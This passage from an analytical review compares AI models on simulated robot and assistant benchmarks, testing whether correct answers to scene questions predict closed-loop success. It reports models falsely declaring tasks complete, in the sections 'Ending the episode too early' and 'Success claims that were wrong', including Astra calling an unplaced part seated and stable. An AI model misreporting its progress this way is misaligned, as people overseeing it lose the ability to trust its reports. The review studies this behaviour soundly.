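Some of the credit may have required very little skill. Three tasks involve finding an object from its reflection and rearranging it. In 38 of 39 episodes of these tasks, across all types of system, the object passed the check for being at its destination, but only one of those 38 episodes also met the other requirements. Zhou and colleagues don't report a score for a robot that never moves, which would show how much credit a system can get without acting.

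### Putting the 71.8% in context

The 71.8% figure needs to be compared with the same rate for episodes in which the model got an answer wrong. Zhou and colleagues don't report that rate, but it follows from their totals. Of the 480 language-model episodes, 366 earned no physical credit. The model answered everything correctly in 347 episodes, and 249 of those earned no physical credit. That leaves 480 − 347 = 133 episodes with a wrong answer, of which 366 − 249 = 117 earned no physical credit.

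| | Episodes | No physical credit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers correct | 347 | 249 | 71.8% |
| At least one wrong | 133 | 117 | 88.0% |
| Total | 480 | 366 | 76.3% |

If answers were unrelated to actions, about 265 of the 347 episodes with all answers correct (76.3%) would have earned no credit, only 16 more than actually did. Models earned some credit in 28% of these episodes and 12% of the rest, and full credit in 11% and 3%, respectively. Correct answers went with somewhat better action but were far from sufficient.

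The difference also appears within most individual models, so it doesn't arise only because some models are better at everything. Fable earned nothing in 51% of the episodes where it answered every question correctly and in 76% of the others. Six of the other seven models differ in the same direction, while Jev earned nothing in 88% of both groups. The tasks could still explain part of the difference if those with easier goals also have easier questions.

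The 71.8% also depends heavily on how many very hard tasks the benchmark includes. No system made any progress on 27 of the tasks, which account for 216 of the 480 episodes, so any correct answer in those episodes was paired with a score of zero. On the other 33 tasks, the language models scored zero in 57% of episodes. Zhou and colleagues used reference runs to check that every goal can be met, but they report no human success rate.

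### What a correct answer can mean

A model can answer a question correctly by reporting its own failure. In task T42, Sol had to test objects in physical trials and choose one based on the results. It scored zero for the task but got full marks for a question about which candidate had completed a valid trial. Sol answered "none", which was correct because it hadn't completed one.

Failing to meet a goal may make some questions easier, since a model that leaves the room unchanged can often find the answer in the first pictures. Qwen met two goals and scored highest on questions about the final state (96%), while Fable met the most goals and scored lowest (71%).

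The opposite happened in task T21, where the robot collects a chopping board and two boxes from separate counters and stacks them. Sol grasped a cookie box on its second attempt and released it onto the board at decision 39. Its next command, to raise the arm by 8 cm, failed because a joint had reached its limit. Sol worked around this, placed a shoe box on top at decision 75, and ended the episode at decision 79. The tower stayed upright and still throughout the one-second final check. Sol then gave the wrong answer when asked which order would be the most stable. The question tested something different from the task, since a tower can stand without being in the most stable order.

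It is also unclear how many answers depended on the pictures, because Zhou and colleagues report no baseline without images. Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) include one in *Answering Without Arriving*. Their agent, based on the small model Qwen3-VL-4B, had to find a target in a simulated house and then answer multiple-choice questions about things along a reference route. It reached no target in 200 episodes but answered 45.5% of 800 questions correctly. The same model scored 45.4% with no images, and random guessing would have scored 33%. Giving the model pictures from a replay of the reference route raised the score to 57.4%. WorldLeague has different questions and mostly stronger models, so its score without images could be much lower.

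In a smaller experiment on 12 tasks, Zhou and colleagues tested whether Sol understood the initial scene by asking it a question before its first move. Sol met the goal in three of the six tasks where it answered correctly and in two of the six where it answered wrongly.

### Ending the episode too early

Models can end an episode by declaring that they are done, and they did so in 279 of the 480 episodes. The goal was met in 41 of these (15%), or in 33 of 271 (12%) without T52, whose goal was met from the start. In 196 of the 279 episodes, the model had earned no credit.

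Models varied widely in how often they had met the goal when they declared completion. Sol had met it in 9 of 17 declared completions, and Gemini-Decision-1 in 1 of 55. When Gemini declared completion without meeting the goal, it had typically used only 19% of its permitted decisions. But some models may have declared completion only because they were about to run out of decisions, so these numbers don't measure false claims of success precisely.

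### One run, one harness and a moving clock

With one run of each of the 60 tasks, Fable's 22% success rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and its four-goal lead over Sol could be due to chance. *RobotWorld* (2026), another benchmark of simulated robot tasks, also ran each of its five models once per task.

Sol is the only system that Zhou and colleagues ran through the whole benchmark twice, using a different random seed each time. Its overall score hardly changed (22.28 and 21.44), but its physical reasoning score fell from 14.29 to zero and its temporal memory score rose from 27.08 to 41.67. Each of these dimensions has only seven or eight tasks, so a single additional success or failure changes the score by over 12 points.

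Sol's success with the tower was one of those that didn't recur. Across the main run, the second seed and two smaller experiments, Sol attempted the tower four times with the ordinary movement commands and succeeded once. The link between answers and actions was more consistent. With the second seed, Sol earned nothing in 32 of the 51 episodes where all its answers were correct, and in 8 of the 9 where at least one was wrong.

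The harness also affects the results. Sol completed one task (T24) with ordinary movement commands but failed it when Zhou and colleagues gave it ready-made skills for grasping and placing named objects. Sol still had to bring the robot within reach, and it aimed 30 of its 52 grasps across three tasks at objects that were too far away. In another task, Sol succeeded with full feedback but failed when the harness no longer reported whether and why a movement had stopped, although Sol answered the question correctly both times.

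The language models also didn't all have the same interface. Gemini-Decision-1 and Jev chose from a fixed list of commands and, unlike Sol, could not look back at earlier pictures. Qwen's low score is weak evidence about its spatial understanding because 70% of its decisions contained no valid command, a problem similar to the badly formatted answers from the Claude models in ROSE.

The simulated world also keeps running while a model thinks, though this may have little effect because most objects stay where they are. The simulated clock seems to run slowly, too. Astra thought for an average of 12 minutes on each constraint-management task, yet one of its successful episodes lasted only 115 simulated seconds. Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the tasks with the clock stopped.

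### Do question scores predict robot control?

Across WorldLeague's eight language models, the correlation between average question score and Interactive Score is about 0.55, but with so few models, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.25 to 0.90. Fable and Jev scored almost the same on the questions (73.6% and 73.2%), but Fable's Interactive Score was six times as high. These figures compare how well models answer questions and control robots overall, so they don't show whether correct answers go with success in the same episode.

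Few benchmarks can provide better evidence of how open-loop results relate to closed-loop success. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) surveys 160 benchmarks and finds that 113 measure closed-loop success, 43 measure open-loop prediction or generation, and only four connect the two.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the most careful comparison across models in *VLM4VLA*. They turned nine open multimodal language models into VLAs by adding the same kind of small network to each, which converts the model's internal state into robot movements. They trained all nine on the same robot data and tested them on three simulated benchmarks. The table shows how the VLAs' success correlated with the original models' scores on question-answering benchmarks, with rough intervals calculated from the number of models.

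| Robot benchmark | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Calvin | 0.84 | 0.40 to 0.97 |
| SimplerEnv | −0.36 | −0.83 to 0.40 |
| Libero | −0.19 | −0.76 to 0.54 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's general abilities poorly predict how well it will control a robot. The results on SimplerEnv and Libero support this, but they can't rule out a moderate positive relationship. Each model had only 96 trials on SimplerEnv, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points. Because all nine scores lie within 16 points of each other, random variation of that size would hide most real relationships.

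The strong correlation on Calvin is also doubtful. The six Qwen models completed between 3.9 and 4.1 tasks in a row on average, and the smallest of them did best. The other three models completed between 3.1 and 3.5, so the correlation comes largely from the gap between the two groups. But those three had not taken the full set of question-answering tests, and Zhang and colleagues estimated their scores from a few specialised ones.

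Their training experiments are more informative. Without any training on images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's Calvin score fell from 4.06 to 1.77, so robots benefit from what these models learn before robot training. But none of the seven kinds of extra training they tried raised the Calvin score. Training on one set of questions about robots and space improved a smaller Qwen model's score on similar questions by 60%, while the model's Calvin score fell slightly, from 3.86 to 3.76.

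This seems to conflict with *DriveHierarchy*, where training on questions about traffic greatly improved a model's driving. But that model had no training in driving, so it had more to gain from any related training. The models in *VLM4VLA* all trained on robot data after the extra questions, which may have made the questions redundant.

Zhang and colleagues also found a likely reason for the weak link. The part of the model that processes images seems to pick out features useful for answering questions but not for controlling an arm. When they kept that part fixed during robot training, Qwen3-VL-4B succeeded in 27.6% of SimplerEnv trials. When they first trained that part to predict robot actions from real images and then kept it fixed during robot training, success rose to 45.7%.

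Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this difference directly in *Sensorimotor Alignment*. They used recorded robot episodes to check whether the arm moves in similar ways in scenes that a model represents as similar. Across eight of the *VLM4VLA* models, this measure had a correlation of 0.68 with success on SimplerEnv, compared with −0.15 for question-answering scores. Eight models are too few to be confident that the new measure is better. The result also reuses robot scores from *VLM4VLA*, so it isn't independent evidence that question-answering scores fail to predict control.

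Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Unified Embodied VLM Reasoning with Robotic Action via Autoregressive Discretized Pre-training*. They report a "strong positive correlation" between scores on their 6,052 questions about robot scenes and success at manipulation. Their published comparison covers five ways of training a single model, all ending with training on robot actions. The success rates below are averages over three kinds of instruction.

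| Earlier training | Question score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 4% |
| Questions | 82.7 | 2% |
| Robot actions | 0 | 13% |
| Questions and actions | 80.4 | 12% |
| Questions and actions, with more questions in the final stage | 80.4 | 27% |

The correlation between question score and success rate in this table is about 0.04. The model with the best question score had the lowest success rate, and a model that couldn't answer any questions did better. But the table shows that training on questions can help when combined with training on actions. Adding questions to the earlier training raised the rate at which the robot approached the right object from about 51% to 73%, although it completed the task more often only when the final stage also included questions.

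*BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares tasks instead of models. Across 14 manipulation tasks, the rank correlation between accuracy on questions and the robot's success was between 0.56 and 0.71, depending on how the robot was trained. Tasks with easier questions therefore tended to be easier to carry out, but this doesn't mean that a model that answers more accurately would also perform the tasks better. Across ten navigation tasks, accuracy on questions about direction had little correlation with success.

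Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when a robot no longer has to work out the answer. When the instruction named a different target from the one the robot had learned to reach for in that scene, the robot went for the right target in only 16.1% of episodes. Marking the correct target in the camera image raised this to 38.0%. Identifying the target was clearly part of the problem, but most attempts still failed even with the target marked.

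## RoboARCade and InteractiveWorld: which step fails

The robot in the last experiment usually failed even with the correct target marked in its camera image, so steps other than finding the target can also go wrong. RoboARCade and InteractiveWorld, two benchmarks from late 2026, label each failure with the step that caused it. In RoboARCade, where a model moves a robot arm, few failures come from misunderstanding the scene. But in InteractiveWorld, where a model tells a simulated person what to do, most failures start with an error of perception or memory.

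### Sorting the failures of a robot arm

*RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests four models on 22 tasks with simulated robot arms. The model chooses each gripper movement directly, without a trained motor policy. Each task has several subtasks. For example, to start a machine that copies DNA, the robot has to place a plate precisely, close the lid, secure the latch and turn a knob. The score is the share of subtasks completed, averaged over five starting arrangements of each task.

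For every subtask that a model attempted but didn't complete, Sharma and colleagues looked for the earliest of these steps that it got wrong:

- **Visual understanding:** what to do in the scene, such as which object to move.
- **Approach:** how to do it, such as where to grasp the object.
- **Precision:** carrying out a suitable approach accurately enough.

Measurements give each failure a provisional label. For example, a beam that ends up within 25 mm and 6° of its target but misses the 0.6 mm tolerance is labeled a precision failure. A person or a multimodal language model then checks borderline cases between approach and precision failures and identifies visual misunderstandings.

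GPT-6 Astra completed 49.8% of the subtasks, Claude Fable 5.1 43.6%, Claude Opus 5 30.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 14.0%. Only 2–6% of attempted subtasks failed because the model misunderstood what it saw. Astra got stuck in 20% because it lacked a workable plan for the movement and in another 20% because its movements weren't precise enough. Sol got stuck for these reasons in 46% and 29%, respectively.

These percentages exclude subtasks that a model never reached. The models attempted only 62–82% of all subtasks because they ran out of time or got stuck on an earlier one.

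### What a better interface is worth

Astra and Fable each did the whole benchmark with two interfaces. The simpler one provides colour and depth images and carries out each movement immediately. The richer one, VIA, builds a 3D workspace on a screen, where the model can change the viewpoint and position a virtual gripper before moving the real one.

| Model | Interface | Subtasks completed | Cost per attempt |
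|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Colour and depth images | 48.3% | $13.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | VIA | 49.8% | $31.84 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Colour and depth images | 36.8% | $33.16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | VIA | 43.6% | $55.50 |

With 110 attempts per row, Astra's gain of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance, and Fable's 6.8 points might be too. Astra did better with the simple interface than Fable did with VIA, at a quarter of the cost.

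The interface mattered far more in an earlier Anthropic study, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), in which several models attempted kitchen tasks with a simulated arm, such as putting a plate on the stove. When the models controlled the gripper directly, they completed 0% to 5.5% of the tasks.

Berman and colleagues then added a cursor, a small red X that the model can move over the gripper's camera image to find out which object is under it and how far away that object is. On a subset of ten tasks, the cursor raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and labelled outlines of the objects made little difference, even though they contain much of the same information. The models could apparently use a single distance given as a number much better than a full depth map.

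Success also rose sharply when the models supervised MolmoAct, a VLA that proposes each movement for the model to accept, change or replace. But on the standard tasks, every model did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse because it overrode proposals that would have worked. On three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed by itself, Mythos Preview was the only model to solve a substantial share.

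Sharma and colleagues cite a 96.7% result with VIA on three tasks from LIBERO, the same kitchen benchmark. The models and tasks differ too much to compare this exactly with the 5.5% and 32%, but a low score on LIBERO doesn't prove that a model can't do the tasks.

### Second tries and a worked example

RoboARCade lets a model retry a subtask any number of times within the limits on time and movement. With VIA, Astra completed 34% of all subtasks on the first try, 43% within two tries and 50% after five or more. About a third of its successes needed more than one try.

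How well a model recovered depended on what had gone wrong. After a precision failure, Astra's next try succeeded 33% of the time with VIA and 26% with the simpler interface. After a poor approach, Astra's next try with VIA succeeded 22% of the time, but Sol's succeeded only 2% of the time. Sol used a poor approach again in 76% of cases. No model succeeded on the next try after choosing the wrong object, but each model had only 5 to 14 such retries.

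Berman and colleagues also found that newer models benefit more from retries. On simple control problems, such as balancing a pendulum, old and new Claude models usually did about equally well on their first attempts, but the newer ones did better on later attempts.

A model can also learn from a recording. Sharma and colleagues chose five tasks that Astra had fully completed at least once, showed it one successful episode of each, and let it try again from new starting arrangements. Its average score rose from 53.5% to 73.0%. Attempts that ran out of time or movements fell from 19 to 6 out of 50, so the example seems to have helped mostly by giving Astra a workable approach.

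Written advice worked nearly as well. Astra wrote itself instructions based on the successful episode, revised them after seeing graded attempts, and then scored 72.0%. On another task, assembling a gamepad, it had failed all five attempts, so it could base its instructions only on failures. With them, it succeeded in three of five attempts, and in all five after one revision. The sample is tiny, but a change from 0 of 5 to 5 of 5 is unlikely to be luck.

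### Success claims that were wrong

Astra wrongly declared the task complete just as often with the successful example as without it, in 12 of 50 attempts in each condition.

Across the full benchmark, the models wrongly claimed success on 24% (Astra) to 39% (Opus 5) of attempted subtasks when they used VIA. These figures include cases where the model moved on to the next subtask too early. Although the instructions said that ending the episode was final and that the model should check the scene first, Astra was wrong in 20 of the 60 episodes it ended because it believed it had finished. In WorldLeague, the models were wrong in 85% of the episodes they declared complete.

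Some of the false claims were far from true. In one attempt, Astra described a crossbar as seated over its peg and stable, although the part had never been placed.

### Ten models on questions, plans and manipulation

If models rarely misunderstand the scene, their scores on spatial questions should be poor predictors of how well they handle objects. Huang, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026). They ran ten models on Embodied Agent Arena, a collection of 1,000 cases drawn mostly from existing benchmarks. The table gives success rates in percent for five of the models.

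| Model | Spatial questions | Planning | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6 | 70.1 | 44.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4 | 80.3 | 41.8 |
| Qwen-Max | 68.9 | 36.9 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.5 | 48.4 | 47.8 |
| Claude Fable | 62.0 | 63.7 | 24.7 |

Across all ten models, scores on spatial questions have a rank correlation of about 0.82 with planning and 0.50 with manipulation. Excluding Qwen-Max raises the manipulation correlation to about 0.82. Qwen-Max may have done badly partly because it wrote faulty code. On CALVIN, a benchmark of five manipulation goals in a row, 95 of its 200 replies contained syntax errors. Models that answer spatial questions well therefore tend to be better at manipulation, but models with similar question scores can have very different manipulation results.

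Fixing code errors was seldom enough to complete the task. Of the 65 CALVIN episodes with a code error, 62 later ran code without errors, but only three of those reached all five goals. Many models made early progress and then lost control of an object. Fable and Astra both reached the first goal in seven or eight of ten episodes, but Astra reached the third in seven and Fable in none. In another task, DeepSeek's model brought the gripper to within 2.8 mm of its target position above a ball, but four later checks showed that it had not grasped the ball.

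Huang and colleagues also found false success claims in tasks without a gripper. In eight tasks from *HumanCLAW*, the model has to sit a simulated body on a piece of furniture. Gemini 4 Argon got within 20 cm and gave the command to sit in seven of them, and Astra did so in five, but neither ever succeeded. In one episode, Gemini reported that it was seated and then stopped.

### Giving instructions to a simulated person

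*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for motor skill. The model under test acts as an assistant in a pair of smart glasses. It sees what a simulated person sees and gives spoken advice. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, plays the person and turns the advice into commands such as "grab the cup", which the simulator carries out reliably. In one of the 120 tasks, the person is about to leave home, and the assistant has to remember that the fridge and a window are still open.

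Claude Fable 5.1 did best, fully completing 41.7% of tasks, while the other 11 models completed between 12.5% and 33.3%. The simulated person didn't hold the models back. It completed every task when an assistant that knew the solution gave the advice, and none without advice. When three real people took its place for 36 of the tasks, with Fable as the assistant, they completed 15 or 16, compared with 13 for Gemini.

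To label a failed episode, Wang and colleagues went through the conversation, the images and the results of each action to find the earliest mistake that contributed meaningfully to the failure. They put each episode in one of six categories:

- misreading a visible object or location (perception);
- losing track of what happened, or ignoring the result of an action (memory);
- applying the wrong rule or overlooking a consequence;
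- making a bad plan;
- giving an instruction that the person can't carry out;
- speaking at the wrong time, or not speaking when needed.

If the assistant misreads the label on a form, sends the person to the wrong room and then plans the rest of the task around that form, the episode counts as a perception failure, regardless of the later errors.

Perception and memory errors together made up 70.4% to 85.7% of each model's first errors, but the split between them varied widely. Perception errors were 69.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's first errors, while Kimi K3 made slightly more memory errors (39.2%) than perception errors (33.8%).

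When Wang and colleagues let three models keep a growing list of facts and events, the notes helped less than we would expect if forgetting were the main problem. They raised success by 5 to 15 points on tasks about finding things and preventing mistakes, but the other results were mixed. Over all 120 tasks, the published rates imply gains of two tasks for Fable, one for Sol and seven for Gemini. Notes can't correct a misreading, because a model can only write down what it has noticed.

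### The same 120 tasks as single questions

Wang and colleagues also made a static version of each task. They stopped the recording just before the assistant had to decide something and asked one question about it. These are average success rates for the eight models that took both tests, rounded to whole percentages:

| Kind of task | Single question | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Making a decision | 65 | 61 |
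| Preventing a mistake | 68 | 28 |
| Helping a blind user | 53 | 31 |
| Planning | 48 | 19 |
| Finding an object | 47 | 26 |
| Step-by-step guidance | 44 | 13 |

Decision tasks, which often depend on a single judgment, had almost no gap. Part of the gap in guidance arises because the single-step question requires only the next instruction, while the full task requires a series of them and so gives the model more chances to fail. The gap in prevention probably arises because asking whether the assistant should interrupt hints that something might be wrong, while in the loop the model has to detect the problem without a hint.

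The models got almost half of the static questions wrong, although they only had to look at the images and answer. Some questions lacked enough evidence for an answer, and Wang and colleagues counted those as failures, but the scenes were evidently hard to read or remember even without closed-loop control.

### Advice that comes too late

In InteractiveWorld, the assistant gets a chance to speak after each action, so a slow reply isn't penalized. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when the user doesn't wait. Its simulated users cook, do housework or change phone settings, and make scheduled mistakes, such as adding the wrong ingredient. A task counts as a success only if the user finishes it within about twice the time of an error-free run.

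Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 53.5%, but its results ranged from 89.3% for phone settings to 14.2% for housework, with 57.1% for cooking. These figures are from tests with a short fixed delay for cooking and housework and no delay for phone settings.

Zheng and colleagues then repeated the cooking and housework tasks with each model's real response time. In the housework simulator, one step lasts 1.2 seconds, long enough for the user to walk one metre. Advice that takes 6 seconds therefore arrives five steps later, when the user may have walked five metres. The table gives the percentage of tasks finished in time.

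| Model | Cooking, fixed delay | Cooking, real delay | Housework, fixed delay | Housework, real delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.1 | 31.8 | 14.2 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60.9 | 33.1 | 15.6 | 12.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.2 | 28.4 | 10.7 | 8.0 |
| Muse Glimmer | 40.7 | 42.7 | 12.4 | 9.3 |

Opus 5.5 correctly identified 86.0% of the cooking mistakes in time to count with the fixed delay, and 64.2% with the real delay. A correct warning could arrive after the user had already made the mistake. Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, moved into first place for cooking only because its score hardly changed.

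Accuracy was a problem as well as speed. Two language models with access to the simulator's true state checked the assistants' replies, and Opus 5.5 passed the check for factual accuracy only about 70% of the time in cooking and housework.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

RoboARCade's 2–6% is a share of all attempted subtasks, including the successful ones, while InteractiveWorld's 70.4–85.7% is a share of failures. Visual misunderstandings make up roughly 5–13% of Astra's failed subtasks, which is still far below InteractiveWorld's range.

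Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took both tests, and each falls within the low range on one and the high range on the other, so the choice of models can't explain the difference in scores.

Another possible reason is that InteractiveWorld labels the first error, while RoboARCade labels the point where a subtask finally got stuck. A model could misunderstand the scene at first, correct itself and then fail on precision. In Sharma and colleagues' data, the share of subtasks in which the model had understood the scene rose by at most 1.8 points between the first and fifth tries, so labelling the first try would add only two or three points to the visual failures. This estimate doesn't cover errors that carry over from one subtask to the next, which InteractiveWorld traces back to their origin and RoboARCade doesn't.

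Who moves the objects matters more. A simulated person who never fumbles can't cause a precision failure, so the other categories must make up a larger share of the failures. But this can't explain how often the models fail. If RoboARCade's models never fumbled and always chose a workable approach, they would complete 94–98% of the subtasks they attempted. In InteractiveWorld, Fable has a partner who almost never fumbles, yet it achieves only 54.8% of the individual objectives. Seeing, remembering or planning must therefore be harder in InteractiveWorld's tasks.

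RoboARCade's objects are on a table, and VIA offers ten camera views of them, while InteractiveWorld has several rooms, objects in closed cupboards and one moving camera, and the model gets at most 32 images per turn. Berman and colleagues found that memory matters little when the scene is in front of the robot. When they deleted most of the history during manipulation tasks, keeping the first ten turns and the latest few, only one model did significantly worse.

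*RoboQuest* (2026) comes closest to separating hidden information from motor skill. Its robots have to search, inspect and test things, and they handle the objects themselves. *RoboQuest* traces each unmet requirement to the first error that the robot did not later repair. Missing evidence was the largest category of failure for all three models, including Astra, whose failures in RoboARCade were almost all about approach and precision. So missing information can be the main problem even when the model controls a robot, if the task hides what the model needs to know. But the two benchmarks label failures differently, which may also explain part of the difference in Astra's results.

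Differences in how the papers label failures could account for much of the rest. Suppose a robot puts a beam down 15 mm from its target and the model declares the job done. RoboARCade counts this as a precision failure and counts the false claim separately. *RoboQuest* labels an unnoticed error a wrong decision if the cameras showed the evidence, and missing evidence if they didn't. InteractiveWorld would count ignoring the result of an action as a memory error. Astra failed a little over 40% of the subtasks it attempted and wrongly claimed success on 24%, so a rule based on the unnoticed error could change the label on about half of its failures.

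Even the 15 mm may have been a visual error, if the model misjudged the distance. The large gain from Berman and colleagues' cursor suggests this happens often, at least with the models of mid-2026. *HumanCLAW* has a similar ambiguity. Its simulator handles balance and movement, and its best model, which succeeded in 16.8% of episodes, was good at reporting when the target was in view. The models mostly failed to judge where their body was and whether they had arrived. *HumanCLAW* attributes this to a lack of self-awareness, but InteractiveWorld would probably classify much of it as a failure of perception or memory.

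Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report how often two people would choose the same category, so the published data can't show how much the results depend on who assigned the labels. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) includes a check of this kind, in which three reviewers independently labelled 30 failed robot episodes. It labels the original error unless the robot recovered from it within its next three replanning attempts, which is a compromise between labelling the first error and labelling the final one. RoboARCade's full records are public, so other researchers could relabel them under InteractiveWorld's rule and measure how much the labels change.
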